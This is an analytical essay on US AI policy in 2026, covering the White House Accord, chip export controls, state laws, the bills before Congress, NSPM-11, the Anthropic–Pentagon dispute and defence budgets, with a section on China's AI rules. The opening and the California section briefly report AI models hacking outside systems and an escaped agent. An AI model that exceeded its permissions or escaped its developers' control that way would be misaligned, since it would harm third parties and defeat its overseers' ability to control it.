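On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

These incidents gave supporters of regulation real cases with identifiable victims, which critics of military AI had lacked in the 1980s. They also weakened the argument for leaving disclosure to the companies, since at least one had been slow to disclose. Even so, Irwin found that Congress was paying little attention in early September, when the Senate was still in recess.

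### The White House Accord

The administration's main response was another set of promises. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general, not only to systems far more capable than people.

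Mascellino sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
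4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

This resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts. But financial auditors work to detailed standards, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no penalties, and the companies have yet to agree on most of the standards, which they promised to discuss at regular meetings. Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the company hires the auditor. Five of the six companies had also made promises to Biden in 2023, all but xAI, which was just starting then.

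Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, and that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories and the president's advisers disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Amodei calling it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord's text is consistent with both views, since it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

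The government has since put some pressure behind the third layer. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group set up in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). No law backs the accord, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking one, but it might reasonably worry about receiving a letter like the one Anthropic got in June.

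### Export controls on chips

The rules on AI chips are older and stronger. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. Its stated aim was to slow China's military use of AI. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. As companies had done with computers in the 1990s, Nvidia designed products to fit just under the threshold. Its new chips for China were about as fast as the restricted ones but had slower connections, and the department extended the rule to cover them a year later.

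In January 2025 Biden's officials went further and published limits on chip sales to most of the world. Trump's officials withdrew those limits that May, before companies had to comply. They kept the existing controls on China but loosened them. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than it had been allowed to sell there, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The following month the Commerce Department began considering H200 licence applications case by case, but it still kept Nvidia's newest chips out of China.

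It is odd to sell a rival something one considers decisive for national power, even at a 25% commission. Supporters of the chip sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give Nvidia money for research. Opponents think China is short of computing power and that the chips would help it catch up. Both arguments are about how to beat a rival and have little to do with whether AI is safe.

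Enforcement is also in doubt. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he denied knowing about it and that a Republican congressman accused him of "very willful blindness". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is due to appear before a Senate committee on 17 December.

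### State laws

California has the most important rules on AI hazards already in force. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

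New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027.

The California law mostly requires disclosure. A company can still decide how much risk to accept, as long as it publishes its plan and follows it. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company like Anthropic, valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November. But the law does make the promises in a company's plan legally binding, and incident reports would make it harder for a company to keep quiet for weeks about an escaped agent.

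The federal government has tried to stop states from making binding rules on AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But only Congress or the courts can override those laws, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026 it published a report, commissioned by Newsom, that recommended mandatory safety standards and independent monitors inside AI companies. The report also recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human help. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom in January, promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations. They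 think states are now the best hope for quick action.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for Congress because the law already forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic warned the investigation could be costly and might change how it designs its models.

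Voluntary commitments have more force than they seem to. If a company says publicly that outside auditors check its models, and they do not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. But the commission generally acts after the event, and it can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. A company that promised nothing would also be safer from such a case than one that broke its promises.

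State attorneys general are also using consumer law. In October, eight of them sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

### The bills before Congress

At the start of 2026, Congress was far from passing binding rules. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents closely followed the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed so far, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected,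 according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Obernolte argued that the bill would spare smaller companies because it covered only developers that spent heavily on AI research. One co-sponsor, Scott Peters, also wanted a single set of national standards.

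Trahan revised the bill in November to let states have stronger laws and to add recursive self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks. Obernolte has not joined the new version. Two more proposals appeared within weeks, and Hashim and colleagues compare all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

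| Bill | Who would test models | What it would add | Support in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Trahan, after an earlier bipartisan version |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Approval before a company can release an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards and liability for harm to third parties | Two Democrats and one Republican |

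The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models improve, or how much it puts into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider the act the strongest of the three. Most of it would take 18 months to come into force, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. They also think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's existing approach into law. The June letter to Anthropic partly supports this, since officials evidently can hold a model back when they want to. Under a licensing law, companies would at least know in advance what they had to do and have grounds to appeal.

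The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for advanced AI. The magazine *Reason* argued that the definitions would make some of today's AI illegal. This is a serious problem for any ban on something that does not exist yet, because lawmakers have to forbid its early signs, which may already be in ordinary products. In November Casar called on Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

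Other bills have more modest aims. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee responsible for much technology policy, has said he supports a kill switch. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state laws.

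### The arguments over a federal law

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues from experience with social media, where Congress let companies regulate themselves and, in his view, failed. He wants independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that would never volunteer. This is a good answer to the accord, which does not cover developers that did not sign it. Supporters also deny that safety rules must slow the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Early aviation history partly supports him, since airlines wanted federal licences to reassure their passengers. But the SAFE AI Act might limit how good models can be, and a pilot's licence put no such limit on aeroplanes.

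The administration objects that heavy regulation would stifle an industry in which the United States leads the world. This objection is weak against a duty to report incidents, which places little burden on companies, and much stronger against a limit on progress. If American companies had to slow down and Chinese ones did not, the United States would be showing restraint alone, which is its worst outcome in both of the games described earlier. Many people who want a slowdown accept this. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government in July to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, rather than asking the United States to stop by itself.

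A weak law could also be worse than none. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and could use up Congress's willingness to act. This worry is plausible, given that the Atomic Energy Commission neglected some safety questions.

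None of these bills had become law by 4 December. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats, who won the midterm elections in November, will then control Congress, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Rules for hazards and rules for rivals

Binding federal rules have therefore come from alarm about rivals, whereas alarm about hazards has so far led to binding rules mainly in the states. The chip controls remain in force, in a looser form, after more than four years and a change of president. Biden's reporting rule did not survive, and the export order against Anthropic lasted less than a month and may not have been about safety. No federal statute requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it.

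US law makes it much easier for a president to act against China than against dangerous AI at home. A 2018 statute gives the president standing authority over exports, so the Commerce Department can restrict chips, or a single company's models, without a vote in Congress. Biden had no equivalent power over dangerous AI at home and had to use a Cold War law about defence production. Some officials probably fear China more than AI, but even a president equally worried about both would have found it quicker to act against China.

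The delay is also not yet unusual. Three and a half years have passed since the extinction statement, while guidelines for genetic engineering took three years and the Pentagon's decision on blinding lasers took nine. But those technologies changed slowly enough for a late rule to be useful. An AI law that takes 18 months to come into force may take effect after several new generations of models have been released.

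## Has alarm about AI produced a military research drive in the United States?

In March 2021, nineteen months before the first controls on AI chips, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Congress had created the commission. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was his deputy. The commission wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025.

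The commissioners were mainly alarmed about a rival, but they also saw hazards. They asked for better testing of military AI and a clear public promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons because they thought nobody could verify compliance and doubted that Russia or China would keep to it.

### What the commission asked for and what Congress paid

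The commission wanted Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025.

Congress provided far less than these sums. The plan called for $16 billion in fiscal 2025, but civilian agencies had roughly $3 billion for AI research that year by the government's count. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI that year, less than a quarter of what the commission had wanted. These comparisons are rough, because agencies decide what counts as AI and some military spending is secret, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

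The commission's request for chipmaking subsidies did much better. In 2022 Congress appropriated about $52 billion for American semiconductor factories and research. The commission deserves only part of the credit, since members of Congress had introduced an early version of the law in 2020 and a chip shortage during the pandemic helped it pass.

Some of the commissioners worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. These companies could expect to sell AI services to the government, so they would gain if Congress believed the commissioners' warning, though the warning may still have been right.

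Military research on AI continued in the meantime, without much urgency. DARPA announced in 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion on it over about five years. That is a large programme, but it is hard to call it a response to a warning that came three years later.

### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, has a more urgent tone. He wrote that rivals were using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. But most of his instructions are about getting existing AI into service. The text that the White House published has four "pillars":

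1. **Adoption.** Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove obstacles to using it, and give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay.
2. **Adaptation.** They should normally start with commercial or open-source AI and modify it. They may develop their own if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.
3. **Assurance.** They must make sure that the AI they use is reliable and controllable, and that no supplier can switch it off.
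4. **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their people use AI, and they may not use it for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

The second pillar, the most relevant here, permits the government to build its own models but treats that as the exception. Trump also asked for a plan to give the agencies enough computing power, including high-security data centres and a range for testing AI, but only if Congress provides the money. Other provisions offer companies help protecting their models from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better one's answers. The help includes vetting staff and sharing intelligence, and companies can refuse it.

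The rule about suppliers is stricter. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or significantly change, without the government's knowledge and approval, a system that American forces depend on. Otherwise, a company could withdraw a model in the middle of a military operation planned around it.

If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, it might conflict with this rule. A developer with a military contract could then be legally required both to have a kill switch and not to have one. Congress could probably resolve the conflict by exempting military systems or by letting the government control the switch. Neither change would help much if the danger came from the military system itself and the officer in charge did not recognise it.

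As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year if national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Trump also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive dates from 2012, and Biden's officials revised it in January 2023. It has never banned such weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

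The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and must review it every year after that. It is unclear whether he has issued the new version or what it changes.

Whether a weapon needs special approval could depend on how officials define "autonomous weapon". Suppose an operator draws a box on a map and a drone attacks any armoured vehicle it finds inside. The drone may need no special approval if officials decide that the operator has chosen the targets, but it does if they decide that the drone has chosen them. People already disagree about what the term means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the new directive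 might radically change the American approach to AI in war.

### Whether the memorandum changed much

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed in October 2024. Biden also wanted the military to use more AI. The full title of his memorandum, recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, mentions both harnessing AI for national security and fostering its safety.

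In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assessed the change at the request of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, found more continuity than change. Both Biden and Trump made human commanders responsible for what AI does, and he thought an update to the weapons directive was sensible and already on its way. He worried more about whether the Trump administration would follow its own rules, since it had spent eighteen months acting as if nothing limited the president's power.

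Others saw a sharper break. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from caution to speed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Horowitz seems right about the principles, but less so about the detailed rules. Biden's officials had issued a framework that prohibited specific uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum and the guidance that came with it, and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy. The new policy may prohibit mostly the same uses. Until officials publish it, only general principles and existing law limit what an agency may do with AI.

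Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, focused more on who owns the technology, describing the United States as a major customer for something "it did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Officials therefore try to influence the companies as a powerful customer would. They offer large contracts and help with security, buy from several rivals so that none becomes indispensable, and threaten to end the contracts of companies that reject their terms. They are also building their own ability to test models, a job Biden had left mainly to a civilian standards agency.

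This is very different from the early nuclear programme, which the government owned. It also differs from early computing, when the air force paid IBM to build machines that did not yet exist. Nguyen describes the government as a dependent customer, but unlike an ordinary customer, it can forbid its supplier to export its products, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic for part of June.

### The dispute with Anthropic

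The argument over who controls military AI became public months before NSPM-11. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

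Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a court's account. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

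The Pentagon had lost a supplier over ethics before, in 2018, when Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. The military then turned to other companies. This time Hegseth also told military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the supply chain label has cost it billions of dollars.

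Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

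On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to exclude a company that would not allow all lawful uses, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but those contractors may use Claude for their other customers.

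Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

Both sides in this dispute argued that unreliable AI could get people killed. Anthropic said that AI was not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation, a prospect the appeals judges called "deeply sobering". The two sides disagreed about which failure was worse and who should decide. Refusing to sell a weapon component is the most direct restraint a company can exercise, and the Pentagon treated Anthropic's refusal as a security risk.

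Anthropic's refusal may have had little effect on what the military can do, since its competitors also sell frontier models. But the Pentagon has lost a supplier, and Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the technology and talent of one of the world's leading AI companies. If Hegseth had been running a crash programme to get the best military AI as quickly as possible, he probably would not have excluded a leading developer.

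### The Super Intelligence Force and the Genesis Mission

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials rather than the weapons laboratory or branch of the armed forces its name suggests. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that its job is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World".

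Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

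These people have enough authority to start a large programme, but Trump did not announce a research budget for them. He said they would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. The group's most concrete step so far has been to set the December deadline for hiring safety auditors. By contrast, ARPA, created after Sputnik, had its own research projects from the start.

The Genesis Mission does pay for research. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery by using AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, an average of about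 $18 million each, chosen from more than 5,000 applications.

Genesis divides its money among 278 projects, which is almost the opposite of what General Groves did in 1942, when he concentrated enormous sums on a single weapon. Its aim is also different, because most Genesis researchers will use AI as a tool in other sciences and do not have to build AI more capable than what the companies already have.

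The programme does have a military side. The Energy Department designs and makes American nuclear weapons, a job it inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. In NSPM-11, Trump told it to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission. Nobody has published how much of the $5 billion will go to that work. The science programme could fairly easily become a larger military one, because the department already has the laboratories, the computers and many people with security clearances.

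### A command for drones

Hegseth took the most obviously military step on 30 September, the day after the White House Accord, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the twelfth of the combatant commands through which the United States runs its forces.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan dated 30 November. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The team is due to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this type needs legislation, but the planners noted that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did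 not act.

Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to win the "cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army in expensive armour, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

The plan resembles a crash programme in its one-year deadline and single purpose, but it aims to organise and buy drones, most of which use existing technology. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had shown what cheap drones could do without frontier models. Counting the whole command as a response to alarm about AI would therefore be a mistake.

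### The money for fiscal 2027

Budget figures for AI often mix research with purchases, AI with drones, and what officials have requested with what Congress has appropriated. The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own budget line in its request for fiscal 2026, asking for $13.4 billion under that line. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft and only about $1.2 billion was for the software to make different systems work together.

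The tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025 is more reliable evidence, because Congress appropriated the money directly. The law provided $1.4 billion to expand the industry that makes small drones, about ten times the $145 million it provided to develop AI for attack drones and naval systems. It also provided $250 million for Cyber Command's work on AI and $200 million for automation and AI to help audit the Pentagon's accounts.

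For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon sought about $50 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. If Congress provided all of it, this would be a very large military programme, but much of the money would pay for machines, factories and training. Software that lets a drone recognise a tank takes research, but it runs on a small chip and has little in common with the large models that run in data centres.

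The administration had also built parts of its plan for the year on a budget bill with roughly $350 billion for defence, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, under a procedure called reconciliation. By July, senior Republicans responsible for spending had said they did not expect to pass one. Any drone money that relied on this bill was much less certain than the request's headline figure suggested.

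Adam Lackey complained mainly that Trump had ordered the military in June to adopt AI without setting aside money for it. The Pentagon usually buys AI software for its headquarters with money from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran that began in February had drained them. On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money. The request included $21 billion to replace munitions but no separate line for the software that Trump's orders required. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details.

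Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI software for military planning, and he disclosed that the company would benefit from the funding he wanted. His interest is a reason to doubt that a separate funding line is necessary, since commanders can buy software with general funds if they value it enough. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the money was missing, because NSPM-11 itself makes Trump's instructions subject to the money Congress makes available, and several of them require only a plan or a partnership.

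| Money | Amount | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone industry | $1.4 billion | Manufacturing | Appropriated, July 2025 |
| Cyber Command's AI work | $250 million | Mixed | Appropriated, July 2025 |
| AI for attack drones and naval systems | $145 million | Development | Appropriated, July 2025 |
| "Cybersecurity and autonomy" | $5.1 billion | Not specified | Requested, June 2026 |
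| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Research with AI | Committed by agencies, July 2026 |
| Drones and autonomous systems | About $50 billion | Mostly equipment and its use | Requested for fiscal 2027 |

Secret programmes could change this assessment. Roosevelt hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, and NSPM-11 has a classified annex. But a state project that trained its own frontier models would be hard to hide, because it would need many advanced chips, a lot of electricity and researchers whose former colleagues would notice their absence.

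### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as a share of the economy

Even after adjusting for inflation, dollar totals make projects from the 1940s and 1960s look small because the economy has grown so much. Deborah Stine compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo in a 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service and found that spending on each peaked at about 0.4% of American output.

The American economy now produces about $32 trillion a year, so the same share would be 0.004 × $32 trillion, or roughly $128 billion. A generous estimate of annual federal spending on AI research would include $3 billion for civilian agencies, the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal 2025, and the entire $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, as if agencies would spend it all in one year. The total is about $10 billion, some of which may be counted twice.

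| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, scaled to today | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Federal AI research, generous estimate | $10 billion | 0.03% |
| Drone request for fiscal 2027, if fully funded | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Planned capital spending by four technology companies, 2026 | Over $600 billion | About 1.9% |

Federal spending on AI research is therefore about a thirteenth of what a project on the old scale would cost. Even the whole drone request would be well under half of that cost.

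The last row gives the spending plans that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had announced by early 2026. As a share of the economy, their combined planned spending on data centres and other capital was nearly five times that of the Manhattan Project at its peak. Some of that money is for ordinary cloud computing or for buildings abroad. Construction is also not usually considered research, though most of the Manhattan Project's money went on production plants too.

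Today's federal AI budget is a poor guide to what it will be in a few years. Uranium was also a minor research topic until shortly before the Manhattan Project began. If the government suddenly decided it needed its own frontier models, it could ask Congress for far more, and $128 billion is less than the Pentagon now spends in two months.

Military spending on AI research is a poor guide to how alarmed officials are. In 1942 no company would have built a uranium plant for itself, so the government had to pay for one. Today companies train frontier models to sell to everyone, and the military can rent them. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's service for giving its staff commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov. Officials have fought hardest over the terms of use, as in their dispute with Anthropic.

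## How have China, Europe and the United Nations responded to AI?

American achievements had alarmed Chinese officials several years before the US commission of 2021 warned about China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese armed forces, discussed whether software that could plan better than a Go champion might also plan better than a general. That October President Barack Obama's White House published two papers on AI policy and research. Both were mainly about civilian benefits and risks, but officials in Beijing saw them as signs that the United States was making AI a national priority.

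### China's plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the top Chinese Go player, Ke Jie. The *New York Times* reported that two professors who had advised the government called AlphaGo's 2016 match a kind of Sputnik moment. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. As with Sputnik, some of the work had begun before the shock, as Chinese ministries were already working on a smaller AI plan.

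China's AI plan was mostly a response to rivals, but it also set a 2025 date for the first AI laws, ethical rules and methods of assessing safety. American officials then cited the plan as evidence of China's ambitions, and the American chip controls of 2022 gave Chinese leaders another reason to want domestic chips. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could now buy because they were building their own supply (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is close to a textbook security dilemma, although each government also wanted a strong AI industry for its own sake.

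### Military-civil fusion

One of the plan's tasks was to strengthen "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing civilian technology and researchers with the armed forces and military inventions with industry. Chinese leaders had tried versions of this for decades. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to promote it.

The Chinese state has strong legal powers over companies, but its need for a national strategy suggests that cooperation with the army did not come easily. Private firms had trouble getting security licences, and the state-owned arms makers did not welcome competition. American officials have nonetheless often described the policy as if every Chinese company gave the army whatever it asked for.

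Procurement records give a better idea of what the PLA buys. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined about 66,000 of them from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, under 1% of the official military budget. The purchases included systems for analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures, and helping drones navigate and recognise targets. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. The two programmes may therefore be similar in size, but the years and definitions differ, and the records omit the most secret Chinese contracts.

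The PLA can also get frontier models more easily than the Pentagon can. Three leading Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, publish their models' weights (Zhou 2026, *From Technological Change to Global Governance*), so anyone can download the models and run them on their own servers. In 2025 Reuters found that the PLA had requested DeepSeek's models in tenders. A developer that has published its weights has little power to stop an army from using them, so a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic is much less likely in China.

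### Binding rules on algorithms and chatbots

China regulated consumer AI earlier than the United States or Europe. Its first rules, in force since March 2022, cover the algorithms that recommend videos, news and products. Companies must register influential algorithms with the government and let users turn recommendations off. Rules on faked images and voices followed in January 2023.

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and must pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also answer at least 95% of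 another 500 acceptable questions, so that a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

China's 2022 rules cap fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but officials can suspend a service, which is a far greater threat to a company.

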